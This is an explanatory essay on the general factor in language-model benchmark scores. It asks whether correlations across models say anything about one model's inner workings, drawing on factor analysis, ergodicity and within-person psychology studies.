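# Do capability correlations across AI models show how a single model works inside?

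## The general factor found across language models

In AI evaluation, the general factor is a statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in models' scores across many tests. Researchers have computed it mostly for large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers measure these models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring the answers. GSM8K contains grade-school arithmetic problems, GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. A model that scores well on one of these benchmarks usually scores well on the others, even though they seem to have little in common.

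Psychologists have known of the same pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman reported that scores on different mental tests correlate positively and proposed a general factor, *g*, to explain it. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) put the average correlation among human cognitive tests at about 0.45 to 0.50 and the variance explained by *g* at 40 to 50 percent. These figures are usually higher for language models, and what they mean depends a good deal on how researchers compute them.

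### From a table of scores to one dimension

The raw material is a table with one row for each model and one column for each benchmark. Since benchmarks use different units, the analyst first standardizes each column: subtract the column's average, then divide by its standard deviation. A standardized score *z* of +1 then means "one standard deviation better than the average model in this table." The correlation between two benchmarks *j* and *k* is the average, over all *n* models *i*, of the product of the two standardized scores:

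*r*(*j*,*k*) = (1/*n*) Σ *z*(*i*,*j*) × *z*(*i*,*k*)

A correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order with the same relative spacing, and 0 means that scores on one have no linear relationship to scores on the other. The correlations for every pair of benchmarks form the correlation matrix, a square table with ones down its diagonal. If every other entry is positive, the benchmarks form a positive manifold.

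Principal component analysis condenses this matrix. It finds a weight for each benchmark so that the weighted sum of standardized scores, called the first principal component, varies as much as possible across models. The squared weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights could increase the variance without limit. The second component captures as much of the remaining variance as possible while staying uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Each component's variance is an eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. The eigenvalues add up to the number of benchmarks because each standardized benchmark has a variance of 1.

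If five tests all correlate 0.8 with one another, the first principal component weights them equally, by symmetry. Multiplying the correlation matrix by a column of five ones gives 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2 in every row, so the first eigenvalue is 4.2. The eigenvalues sum to 5, so the first component accounts for 84 percent of the variance. The other four components have eigenvalues of 0.2 and account for 4 percent each.

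By the same arithmetic, the first component of *p* tests with a uniform correlation *r* explains (1 + (*p* − 1)*r*)/*p* of the variance, which approaches *r* as *p* grows. Finding that one component explains 80 percent of the variance is therefore nearly the same as finding that the benchmarks correlate at about 0.8 on average, so the large component is not a further discovery beyond the positive manifold.

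Factor analysis starts from a different place. It treats the scores as effects of something unobserved, a latent variable. For one factor, the statistical model is

*z*(*j*) = λ(*j*) × *f* + *e*(*j*)

where *f* is a model's position on the factor, λ(*j*) is the loading of test *j*, and *e*(*j*) is whatever belongs to that test alone, measurement error included. In this standardized form the loading is simply the correlation between the test and the factor. If the equation holds, and the leftover parts are unrelated to one another, then the correlation between any two tests equals the product of their loadings. In the five-test example each loading must therefore be the square root of 0.8, about 0.89. Squaring a loading gives the share of that test's variance that the factor accounts for, here 80 percent, and the remaining 20 percent is unique to the test.

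The component explained 84 percent of the variance and the factor explains 80 percent, from the same data. The figures differ because principal components have no error term. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) sets out in equations how they reproduce the whole score table, including what is specific to a single benchmark. Some papers instead report a factor's share of the *common* variance, the part that tests share, and by that measure the single factor in the example explains 100 percent. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (Holm, Hansen and Nielsen, 2024) reports results for models on eight tasks in Danish, with 75 percent for the first principal component and 95 percent for one underlying factor. Such a difference probably reflects the method more than the models.

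Analysts can also extract several factors, and they often use parallel analysis to decide how many to keep. They generate random tables of the same shape as the real one, compute their eigenvalues, and keep only the real dimensions whose eigenvalues exceed the random ones. Any set of factors can be rotated into a new set that fits the correlations equally well, so analysts pick the rotation that is easiest to interpret. The rotation can be oblique, which lets the factors correlate with one another, or orthogonal, which keeps them uncorrelated.

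### The studies of 2023 and 2024

In an early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analyzed the scores of 29 models, none newer than early 2023, on 27 tasks from HELM, a large public collection of language tasks. The correlations between tasks were mostly positive and averaged 0.56. Using a procedure that balances fit against simplicity, the researchers settled on three factors, which they labeled comprehension (33 percent of the variance), language modeling (31 percent) and reasoning (17 percent).

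The paper by Burnell and colleagues is the standard citation for the claim that language model ability is not one thing, but its evidence is weaker than that use suggests. With three factors and 27 tasks, the analysis had to estimate 81 loadings from 29 models. The fit was poor by the usual standards of the social sciences, with a comparative fit index of 0.70, where analysts like to see a value above 0.90. Burnell and colleagues expected a poor fit from such a small sample, and a Bayesian analysis that copes better with small samples gave three similar factors. The factors also correlated with one another, comprehension at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.43 with language modeling, which leaves room for a general factor above them.

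Later studies rarely find the language modeling factor, and the tasks behind it may explain why. Its main tasks measured raw next-word prediction on samples of English text. The sample mixed models with and without instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. This tuning correlated with worse scores on the language modeling factor (−0.50) and better scores on reasoning (+0.44). BLOOM and GPT-NeoX, both untuned, scored highest on language modeling but were mediocre at reasoning. A set of tests without raw prediction tasks would be much less likely to separate language modeling from reasoning.

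Ilić and Gignac started with far more models. For the 2024 journal version of their paper, they downloaded scores for 3,862 models from the public repository run by the company Hugging Face. Many were near-copies, since anyone can adjust an open model slightly and upload the result. They filtered the list by score patterns and then by similarity of names, which left 591 models. All the correlations among their 12 tests were positive, from 0.35 to 0.99, with an average of 0.73.

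Ilić and Gignac had used a standard theory of human intelligence to predict four narrower abilities under a general one, but that statistical model produced impossible values (negative variances). Parallel analysis indicated a single factor, but a one-factor statistical model fitted badly. The statistical model that did fit had a general factor running through all 12 tests, a narrower factor for knowledge and reading, and three adjustments for pairs of tests that resembled each other too closely. Its general factor had an average loading of 0.81 and accounted for 65.6 percent of the variance.

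Correlations between tests were higher across language models than across people partly because of measurement. Human test-takers tire and lose concentration, which adds noise and lowers correlations, while many of the benchmarks are very long and the median reliability was 0.97. Restricting the comparison to six short tests lowered the average correlation to 0.63, still above the human figure. The rest of the gap comes from the narrowness of the tests. None tested spatial ability, and nine of the 12 came from MMLU, a single collection of exam-style questions. The three MMLU composites of factual knowledge correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, about what one would expect from one test cut into three pieces.

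A principal component analysis from the same year gave a similar result. Ruan and colleagues, whose work Kearns summarizes, collected scores on seven benchmarks for 77 models, and the first component accounted for roughly 80 percent of the variance. They wanted to forecast scores on new tasks, and the component's meaning did not matter much for that.

### Newer models and harder tests

Those models are now old, and some of the tests have become too easy to separate the best current systems, but the same pattern appears with newer models and harder tests. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, took scores for 156 models from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests on models from many developers. Their ten benchmarks include competition mathematics, scientific programming, reading long documents and using a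 computer's command line. Parallel analysis again gave one factor, which accounted for 75 percent of the total variance.

The loadings ranged from 0.943 for GPQA Diamond to 0.768 for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. Under the one-factor equation, the correlation between these two benchmarks should be 0.943 × 0.768, or about 0.72. The average of all ten squared loadings is the share of variance the factor explains, 75 percent.

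Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, fixed his hypotheses and thresholds before analyzing a July 2026 snapshot of the same company's leaderboard. The snapshot covered 12 benchmarks and 421 configurations, each a single model at one setting of reasoning effort. The main results rest on the 96 configurations with a score on every benchmark. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. The first eigenvalue was 9.53 out of 12, or 79.4 percent. It would have been about 81 percent if every pair had correlated at 0.79. Random tables of the same shape reached 1.79 for the first eigenvalue and 1.57 for the second. The real table's second eigenvalue was 0.91, below the random value, so parallel analysis kept only one factor.

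This is the best available evidence that the pattern holds among recent models. Four of the 12 benchmarks imitate paid professional work or customer-service tasks that require several steps and tool use, and these correlated with the academic tests almost as strongly as with each other. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which tracks the factor over time, reports that the first component explains even more of the variance, 90 percent, though it covers only five benchmarks and 19 models.

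Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found a lower number. Its Capabilities Index combines 39 benchmarks into one score per model. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the index's underlying data, limited to benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. The first component explains about half of the variance. Its weights in the published list are all positive and fairly even, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

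Half is much less than 75 or 80 percent, and the most likely reason is the choice of tests. Epoch AI's collection includes tests of video understanding, computer-aided design, games and operating a desktop computer. The table also had many gaps. Epoch AI filled them with estimates from the five most similar models, which could raise or lower the figure.

The second component gives positive weight to benchmarks where a model acts on its own over many steps, such as office work in a simulated company (0.42) or operating a computer (0.35 and 0.37), and negative weight to video understanding (−0.35) and the hardest FrontierMath tier (−0.26). It is called "Claudiness" because the five models highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The component is only borderline significant by parallel analysis. Epoch AI takes it seriously partly because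 it fits Anthropic's known focus on agentic coding, which produced models that were good at that and unexceptional at advanced mathematics.

### Why some studies find one factor and others several

In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) ran 60 models on 44 tasks and extracted eight factors, with labels such as long-document comprehension, social and ethical judgment, and graduate-level reasoning. This result contrasts most sharply with the one-factor results, but mostly because the research teams made different choices, not because one of them was wrong.

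| Analysis | Models × tests in the main analysis | Rule for the number of factors | Factors kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 × 27 | Hull method (fit against simplicity) | 3, correlated |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 × 12 | Parallel analysis, then quality of fit | 1 general, 1 narrower |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 × 44 | Eigenvalue above 1; 85% of variance | 8, uncorrelated |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 × 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
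| Zhu | 96 × 12 | Parallel analysis | 1 |

The number of factors found depends heavily on the rule for when to stop extracting them. Maimon and colleagues kept factors with an eigenvalue above 1 and required the set to explain 85 percent of the variance. With 44 tasks, a factor with an eigenvalue of 1 explains only about 2 percent of the variance, so the first criterion is easy to meet. The 85 percent threshold can also mislead. If it were the only rule applied to the five-test example, where one factor accounts for every correlation perfectly, it would lead to a second dimension being added, because the first explains only 84 percent of the variance. Parallel analysis is also fallible. Ilić and Gignac cite an estimate that it picks the wrong number of factors in about a quarter of cases, and with a small sample it can easily miss a real but minor factor.

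The choice of rotation also affects whether a general factor is visible in the results. Maimon and colleagues required their factors to be uncorrelated. If a strong general dimension runs through all the tasks, an orthogonal rotation like this divides it among the new axes, so no single column of loadings shows it. Zhu therefore let the factors correlate when he extracted three from his own data. Two of the three pairs correlated at about 0.7, and he interprets the finer structure as a refinement of one dominant axis. Maimon and colleagues do not claim that eight is the only correct number of skills, but it is useful for their purpose of spotting redundant benchmarks and matching models to jobs.

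The general factor also depends on which tests are in the table. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted tests that neuropsychologists use on patients and gave them to ten models. The overall score correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, but the picture version of Raven's matrices, a classic puzzle test of abstract reasoning, correlated with that average at only 0.09. Ten models is a tiny sample, but a table with a dozen tests like the picture matrices would have a much weaker general factor, and there is no agreed list of tasks that would fairly sample what language models do.

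The sample of models is also unsettled. Kearns doubts that language models form a statistical population, because companies may publish only the models that did well in internal tests, and the field changes so fast that a factor found one year may not recur the next. Epoch AI adds that benchmarks with sparse data over a long period will show inflated correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Treating variants of one model as separate rows also changes the result. When Zhu reduced his table to one row per underlying model, the first factor's share of common variance in a three-factor extraction rose from 74.5 to 90.2 percent.

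Across all these choices, the correlations stay overwhelmingly positive and the first dimension is large, so the general factor is not an illusion. One factor is a good approximation, but the evidence does not support the stronger claim that there is no other structure. Zhu tested this claim directly by hiding one of the work-related benchmarks at a time and predicting its scores from the other 11. The plain average of those 11 accounted for 77 percent of the variance in the hidden scores. Three factors raised that to 81 percent, even though no stopping rule had supported keeping more than one. This modest gain appeared only with linear prediction methods, which fitted best. With methods based on decision trees, the plain average predicted better than the three factors.

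### What the numbers describe

Every figure above, from the 0.56 reported in 2023 to the 79.4 percent reported in 2026, describes differences between models. Each model is one row of scores in these analyses, and neither correlations nor factors can be computed from a single row. Adding ten points to every model's score on every benchmark would not change the results. An ability that all the models had to the same degree would contribute nothing to the factor, however much each model relied on it.

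The general factor could reflect a unified mechanism inside each model, or it could describe the collection of models without corresponding to anything unified in any of them. It could also be a by-product of scale (the parameters, data and computing power that went into each model), with bigger models better at everything for separate reasons. Researchers have also proposed that different tasks draw on overlapping sets of smaller skills, that training on one task transfers to others, that benchmarks resemble each other in format, or that developers choose to improve many abilities at once. Epoch AI calls this last possibility the "contingent" world, as opposed to a "deep" one with a single underlying ability. All of these explanations would produce a positive manifold, and researchers cannot distinguish between them by the size of the first factor.

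## When a pattern across individuals also holds within one individual

Applying a correlation across models to a single model requires assuming that the pattern also holds within that model. Psychologists face the same problem with people, because most of what they know about the structure of intelligence comes from testing many people once each.

In *A manifesto on psychology as idiographic science* (2004), the psychometrician Peter Molenaar argued that a structure found in the differences between people carries over to the variation within a person "only under very strict conditions", which real psychological processes hardly ever meet. ("Idiographic" research studies individuals one at a time.) Lundh quotes the passage in *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* (2023).

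Those conditions come from the mathematics of ergodicity. In physics, a process is ergodic if following one particle for a long time gives the same statistics as observing many particles at one moment. In psychology, ergodicity means that statistics computed across people equal those computed within each person over time. If mental test scores were ergodic, psychologists could learn how one person's abilities rise and fall together from day to day by testing many people once each.

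### The two conditions

The first condition, homogeneity, is that every individual has the same statistical structure. The second, stationarity, is that this structure does not change over time. In *Ergodic Subspace Analysis*, von Oertzen, Schmiedek and Voelkle (2020) write both in terms of covariance, which is the average product of two scores' distances from their own means. (Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the correlation.) If Σ(*i*,*t*) is the table of covariances among the tasks for person *i* at time *t*, ergodicity requires

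Σ(*i*,*t*) = Σ for every *i* and every *t*

This rule fails if even one person has a different table on one day. Nobody can test it completely, because that would require observing the same person at the same moment many times. A weaker version requires only that each person's table, averaged over time, and each day's table, averaged over people, equal the same Σ.

Taken literally, the conditions cover averages as well as covariances, so everyone would have to fluctuate around the same level, with no lasting differences in ability. People plainly fail this requirement, and so do language models. The narrower question that remains is whether the pattern of correlations between individuals is the same as the pattern within them.

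### Why the two patterns can differ

Suppose that several individuals each take two tasks, *j* and *k*, on the same number of occasions. Every score is the individual's own average on that task plus a deviation on that occasion. The covariance over all the scores then splits into two parts:

total covariance (*j*,*k*) = covariance of the individuals' averages + average covariance within individuals

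Multiplying out the scores also produces mixed terms, each an average times a deviation, but these cancel because each individual's deviations add up to zero. Neither of the remaining parts constrains the other. For example, adding 20 points to all of one individual's scores changes that individual's average but not how the scores vary from occasion to occasion.

Suppose three models average 40, 60 and 80 on each of two tasks. Under one prompt, each model scores 5 points above its average on the first task and 5 below on the second. Under another prompt, these shifts are reversed, so switching prompts moves the two scores in opposite directions.

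| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 45, 35 | 35, 45 | 40, 40 |
| Model B | 65, 55 | 55, 65 | 60, 60 |
| Model C | 85, 75 | 75, 85 | 80, 80 |

The correlation between the models' average scores is +1, because a model that is better at one task is better at the other by the same amount. Within each model the correlation is −1, since whatever helps on one task hurts on the other. The covariance of the averages is (400 + 0 + 400)/3, or about 267, and the covariance within each model is −25, so the total covariance is about 242. The total variance is 267 + 25 = 292, so the correlation over all six pairs of scores is 242/292, or about 0.83.

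A leaderboard would normally test every model under one prompt. The three pairs in the first column correlate at +1, as do the three in the second, so the trade-off would not show up even if a thousand more models of this kind were tested.

The pooled correlation depends heavily on how much the models differ. If the models averaged 58, 60 and 62 instead, the correlations would still be +1 between models and −1 within them, but the pooled figure would fall from 0.83 to −0.81. In a collection that runs from weak models to very strong ones, the differences between models can outweigh almost any pattern within them.

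In Simpson's paradox, a relationship in a whole group reverses inside its parts. The ecological fallacy is assuming that a group's relationship applies to each member. In a standard example, fast typists tend to make fewer errors than slow ones, but any given typist makes more errors when hurrying. This happens because skill, which differs between typists, improves both speed and accuracy, while each typist has limited attention to divide between the two.

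### The COGITO study

The best human evidence about mental tests comes from the COGITO study in Berlin, where 101 adults aged 20 to 31 each did the same nine tasks on about 100 days over roughly half a year. Three tasks measured perceptual speed (e.g. deciding whether two strings of digits are identical), three measured episodic memory (e.g. recalling a list of words in order), and three measured working memory (e.g. holding four digits in mind while adding to and subtracting from them).

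Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020), in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, computed a correlation matrix for each person from that person's daily scores. They compared these matrices with between-person matrices from a pretest that everyone took before the daily sessions. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the amount of information lost when one matrix is used to describe data that follow the other, and summed it over both directions. The result is zero when the matrices are identical.

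People's daily scores diverged from the between-person pattern by 5.90 on average. If everyone had followed that pattern, chance would have produced an average divergence of about 0.85. No one's 95 percent confidence interval included 0.85. The interval was 1.93 to 4.03 for the person closest to the pattern and 12.24 to 24.21 for the person furthest from it. People also differed from one another by 6.84 on average, so homogeneity did not hold either.

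Schmiedek and colleagues give two reference points for these numbers. Setting every correlation between different abilities to zero, which removes the general factor, moves the between-person matrix by only 0.80. Treating the three abilities as a single one moves it by 11.36. The average person's pattern was therefore much further from the group's than a pattern with no general factor would be.

Practice could explain some of this, since people improve at different rates over 100 sessions. The researchers therefore subtracted a smoothed version of each person's scores, leaving only the quicker fluctuations, and repeated the analysis. People then resembled one another more (3.01) but were about as far from the group as before (5.67).

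Two ways of measuring the general factor's strength disagree. The first sums the nine weights of each matrix's first principal component. The sum is 3 if the weights are equal and lower if they are uneven or negative, so it measures how general the component is. The second fits a statistical model with three abilities under a general factor to the average matrix.

| Source of the correlations | Sum of weights, first component | Loading of speed on the general factor | Loading of episodic memory | Loading of working memory |
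|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between persons | 2.93 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Within persons, raw scores | 2.08 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Within persons, trends removed | 1.06 | −0.06 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

The general factor is weaker within persons than between persons by the first measure, and much weaker once the trends are removed. By the second measure, it is if anything stronger in the raw daily scores than between persons. Part of the explanation is that the statistical model describes an average over 101 people, which hides how much they differ. Practice also matters, because when someone slowly improves at everything, all nine scores rise together, which looks like a general factor. With the trends removed, perceptual speed is no longer part of the general factor, and the working memory tasks have little in common even with one another (loadings of 0.16 to 0.44 on their own ability factor).

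So "the general factor is much weaker within persons" is a fair summary for individuals and for short-term fluctuations, but less so for change over months. The smoothing window was also only a few sessions wide, so it would have removed a two-week dip in performance along with the effects of practice.

A prediction test supports the same conclusion without relying on any factor. The researchers predicted each person's score on one task on a given day from that person's other eight scores that day. With the trends removed, for almost all the tasks, predictions based on the between-person correlations were no better than guessing the person's own average. Predictions based on each person's own correlations were the best, but they had an advantage because the researchers calculated those correlations from the same days they were predicting.

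Noise in day-to-day performance would weaken correlations, but an earlier COGITO analysis found reliable differences between days on all nine tasks, beyond the variation within a day. *Within-Individual Variation in Cognitive Performance Is Not Noise* (Vaughan and Birney, 2023) cites two other studies in which within-person variability was typically about half as large as between-person variability.

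Stationarity also failed. When everyone retook the tests after the daily sessions, the between-person pattern had shifted by 4.15 from the pretest. Before the sessions, working memory scores correlated with reasoning on a standard intelligence test at 0.82 to 0.96, depending on how fast the items appeared, but afterwards the correlations were 0.50 to 0.68. A hundred repetitions had probably changed what the tasks measured, for example because people had worked out strategies for them.

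Schmiedek and colleagues suggest several reasons for the mismatch. Genes and schooling differ between people but hardly vary within a young adult from one week to the next, so they can only contribute to the between-person pattern. Someone who is tired or stressed may keep up the effort on favorite tasks and put less into others, which would create negative correlations within that person. They had no data on motivation for each task, so they could not check this. Their study also covers only young adults and three kinds of ability, and it uses working memory as a proxy for reasoning because reasoning tests are not usable over 100 repetitions.

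### Which parts of the pattern carry over

Von Oertzen and colleagues applied Ergodic Subspace Analysis to the same data to find where the two patterns agree. The method finds weighted combinations of tasks and measures whether each varies more between people or within them. It averages the between-person and within-person covariance matrices and rescales the tasks so that the averaged matrix has a variance of 1 in every direction. For each combination, it subtracts the within-person share of the variance from the between-person share. The result runs from +1 (all between people) to −1 (all within), and a combination near zero is roughly ergodic.

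The typists are a simple example. Suppose speed and accuracy correlate at +0.5 between people and −0.5 within them, and all variances are 1. The correlation in the averaged matrix is then zero. "Speed plus accuracy" gets 75 percent of its variance from differences between people and 25 percent from variation within them, so its value is 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.5. For "speed minus accuracy", the shares are reversed and the value is −0.5.

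In the COGITO data with trends removed, the combination furthest toward the between-person end had positive weights on all nine tasks, which makes it the general factor. Its value was 0.314, or about 66 percent between persons and 34 percent within. The combination at the other end, with a value of −0.542, contrasted comparing numbers with comparing letters. On days when people were unusually quick at one, they tended to be slow at the other. Three of the nine combinations had values within 0.1 of zero, the cutoff von Oertzen and colleagues suggest for calling a combination ergodic.

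The general factor is thus the part of the human pattern that carries over least to individuals, though some of it appears within persons. This result is more moderate than the divergence figures suggest, partly because the analysis again averages over people. The values are also only relative, so a combination can score as perfectly ergodic and still explain almost nothing at either level.

### Evidence from outside ability testing

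Research on emotion, personality and the brain has found mismatches similar to those in COGITO. Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, used six samples with 87 to 94 participants. They measured each participant about as many times as there were people in the sample, so they could fairly compare variation across people with variation over time. The averages were fairly similar, but the spread around the expected value was two to four times larger within individuals than within groups.

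Lundh recounts an example involving fear and avoidance. Across people, the two always correlated positively, as one would expect. Within individuals, the correlation varied widely, and for a few people it was negative, meaning they were more likely to approach a situation when they felt more afraid.

Lundh also describes a study from Molenaar and Campbell's *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology*, in which people repeatedly filled in a questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits. Those five factors come from differences between people. When Molenaar and Campbell analyzed each person's answers over time, they found two factors in some people and three or four in others.

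The largest recent study, *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control* (Mistry, Branigan and colleagues, 2026), analyzed brain scans of 4,423 children who had to press a button when an arrow appeared but hold back if a stop signal followed. A statistical model estimated how quickly each child could stop on each trial.

Children who stopped faster on average showed more activity in many brain regions when they stopped successfully. Within a given child, however, several of the same brain networks were more active on trials where the child stopped more slowly. The pattern across children therefore doesn't show that more activity makes a child stop faster. The children also weren't homogeneous. When the researchers split them by how they adjusted their expectation of a stop signal, the two groups had opposite within-child relationships in half of the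 brain networks.

These correlations are between brain activity and behavior, not between tests, so they have no direct bearing on a general factor. The correlations across children were also weak, and the maps include values as low as 0.05. The study is still useful because it shows a reversal in a very large sample, which makes chance an unlikely explanation.

### What a failure of ergodicity implies

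A pattern across individuals can also hold within one individual without ergodicity, although ergodicity guarantees that it does. Adolf and Fried make this point in *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, a 2019 reply to Fisher and colleagues.

Suppose that, for the three models above, the second prompt lowered both scores by 10 points instead of raising one and lowering the other. The correlation within each model would then be +1, matching the correlation between models, even though the models' different averages violate strict ergodicity. Someone who inferred the within-model pattern from the leaderboard would be right, but could not know that from the leaderboard alone.

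Adolf and Fried prefer to think of a continuum, which includes cases where the patterns across and within individuals match once researchers control for whatever makes individuals differ or change. They call this conditional equivalence. Among typists of equal skill, for example, the positive correlation between speed and accuracy should disappear, which brings the group pattern closer to the pattern within each typist. Random assignment can similarly balance out known and unknown differences between people, which lets researchers estimate a treatment's effect on the average person.

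This is a reasonable correction, but it does not remove the need for within-person data. Researchers have to know what to control for, and they can only check whether they have succeeded by measuring individuals repeatedly. Borsboom and Haslbeck, in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, take a less hopeful view and hold that results from one level rarely transfer to the other without unrealistic assumptions. (Borsboom has long argued that a latent variable computed from differences between people need not exist inside any of them.)

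A weak general factor within persons does not rule out a single mechanism either. If every mental task depended on one capacity that differed between people but stayed constant in each adult, there would be a strong general factor between persons and none from day to day, because something that never varies cannot make scores vary together. The COGITO results are evidence against a shared capacity that fluctuates enough to move all nine tasks at once. They provide almost no evidence about a stable one. To test for that, researchers would need a way to change the capacity and see what happens to the scores.

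### What can replace days for an AI model

Papers on language models sometimes use "non-ergodic" in a sense unrelated to whether correlations between models also hold within one. They use it to describe training text in which one long document does not reveal the statistics of the whole collection, because each document sticks to its own source or subject.

The psychological version of the problem applies to models, but occasions need a new definition. A model's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers that training sets, and developers normally freeze these before release. A frozen model is therefore stationary over time, unless the developer replaces it under the same name without notice. Practice doesn't affect its results either, because it keeps nothing from one test session to the next unless someone feeds the earlier session back in. Researchers can observe the same model in exactly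 the same state as often as they like, which von Oertzen and colleagues consider impossible with people.

Rerunning a model on the same benchmarks doesn't show how it works inside. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so scores vary a little from run to run. But if every question starts a fresh conversation, chance variation on one benchmark is independent of chance variation on another, so the expected correlation between them over a hundred reruns is zero, whatever the network is like inside. In the COGITO study, by contrast, the same tired or rested person did all nine tasks on a given day, so that person's state could affect every score.

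An "occasion" for a model therefore has to be a change that stays in place while the model takes every test, such as a different prompt, a persona or altered weights. Snapshots saved during training could also serve, but most scores rise as training proceeds, which would create a general factor, as practice did in the raw COGITO scores.

The scarcity of distinct models limits how precisely anyone can compare the two levels, even though prompts and other variations are easy to add. In simulations by von Oertzen and colleagues with 25 individuals, the standard error of the most between-person value was about 0.19. Increasing the number of occasions from 25 to 250 barely reduced it, but with 250 individuals and only 25 occasions it fell to 0.06.

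A bigger difficulty is choosing how to vary the model. A person's sleep, mood and distractions vary from day to day without the experimenter choosing them, but the researcher must choose every change to a model. Telling the model to answer immediately, without working through the steps, would probably hurt its mathematics more than its factual recall, whereas adding random noise to all its weights would probably hurt both. The same model could therefore show a weak correlation between the two abilities under the first kind of change and a strong one under the second.

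## The view that one factor reflects one mechanism

The most direct explanation of the general factor is that every model has some amount of a single underlying ability that affects its score on every test. Ilić and Gignac propose something similar, that language models may share a "common underlying efficiency in processing information and solving problems".

The test with the highest loading in their data, 0.96, was a set of algebra, statistics and econometrics questions, which is a clue to what such an efficiency might be. Ilić and Gignac reason that mathematics requires working precisely, manipulating symbols and correcting errors over several steps, and that a model good at these would also do better on many verbal tasks.

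They are less sure that the factor should be called "intelligence", and call it "artificial general ability" instead. High scores could reflect achievement, meaning what a model has learned from its training, rather than a capacity to handle unfamiliar problems. They recall that when Watson, a system IBM had built to play the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, beat two champions in 2011, the psychologist Douglas Detterman expected it to do badly on reasoning tasks. The distinction matters here because a model could achieve a lot in every subject by learning each one separately, without any efficiency shared across subjects.

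### Deep and contingent worlds

Epoch AI describes a stronger version of the view. In its "deep" world, a single ability governs how well models do on tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can improve a model only by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay to improve all of these abilities.

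AI has resembled each world at different times. AlphaGo played go better than any human and could do nothing else. Early large language models looked more like the deep world, since training to predict the next word of loosely filtered web text was enough for them to beat systems built for particular language tasks.

Epoch AI's post leans slightly towards the contingent world, partly because the "Claudiness" dimension suggests that Anthropic's work on agentic coding did little to improve its models' advanced mathematics. The post treats this as weak evidence and gives more weight to the money developers spend on specialized training data, such as practice environments for particular industries. Developers would have less reason to buy this data if every improvement carried over to everything else. But the post concedes that they might spend this money even if training in one industry also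 helped a great deal in others.

The question was still open in August 2026, when Greg Burnham listed it in Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*. He suggests that a deeper cause could be the maximum length of text over which a model can keep reasoning coherently. This proposal is useful because researchers could try to vary that length in one model and see which scores change. Burnham also notes that Epoch AI's index used to correlate highly with the length of task that models can complete, as measured by the research organization METR, but this is another correlation between models.

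### Psychometric and psychological *g*

Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms for the general factor in human test scores. Spearman thought of it as "mental energy", and Arthur Jensen as processing speed or neural efficiency. The parieto-frontal integration theory identifies it with a particular brain network. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer classes all of these as claims about psychological *g*, a single capacity that causes test scores to correlate, rather than psychometric *g*, which is just the statistical regularity.

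One can accept psychometric *g* and reject psychological *g*. *We Can Boost IQ* explains that process overlap theory interprets intelligence much as we interpret socio-economic status. Researchers calculate a person's status from measures such as income and education. The result is a useful summary, but an increase in status doesn't cause the person's income to rise.

Krakauer applies the distinction to language models. He calls the factor mechanistic if it reflects a shared mechanism, such as the transformer architecture that nearly all the models use, and statistical if it reflects shared training text or just the fact that later models are better. To test which it was, he removed the general factor and checked whether the remaining correlations between benchmarks were stable over time. Four of six pairs kept the same sign from one period to the next. The broad split between reasoning and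 execution looks mechanistic to him, but the finer structure does not.

This test is weak evidence because the two periods contained only eight and seven models. Even a stable correlation between models doesn't show how a single model works inside.

### The case for a single mechanism

A typical language model uses the same weights for law, arithmetic and poetry, and most of its training had one objective, predicting the next word. Ilić and Gignac add that training text on every subject goes through the same procedures. The resulting skills therefore probably have something in common.

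But two abilities can share hardware and still be separate. A laptop runs a chess program and a spreadsheet on the same processor, and deleting the chess program leaves the spreadsheet intact. A faster processor would speed up both, which is the kind of common cause this view requires, but a better chess program would help only with chess. Training could similarly store different skills in different parts of a network, and researchers have to look for shared circuits to find out whether it does. Every model in the table also has a single set of weights, so that feature can't explain the differences between models, and the view requires some other quantity that varies between them.

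Another argument is that a single score predicts results that weren't used to calculate it. For example, Zhu predicted scores on a hidden benchmark from the average of the other 11. In humans, *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria* similarly reports that tests with higher *g* loadings are generally better at predicting performance at school and work. Such predictions make it unlikely that the factor is an accident of one set of tests.

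Prediction only requires the correlations to continue, and they would continue even if they depended on what developers choose to improve. A developer that pays to improve mathematics, coding and law probably pays to improve medicine as well, so a high average on the first three would predict a good score in medicine. Kearns compares latent factors with principal components by using each to predict scores on benchmarks left out of the fit. Principal components can be used this way even though they involve no claim about what causes the scores.

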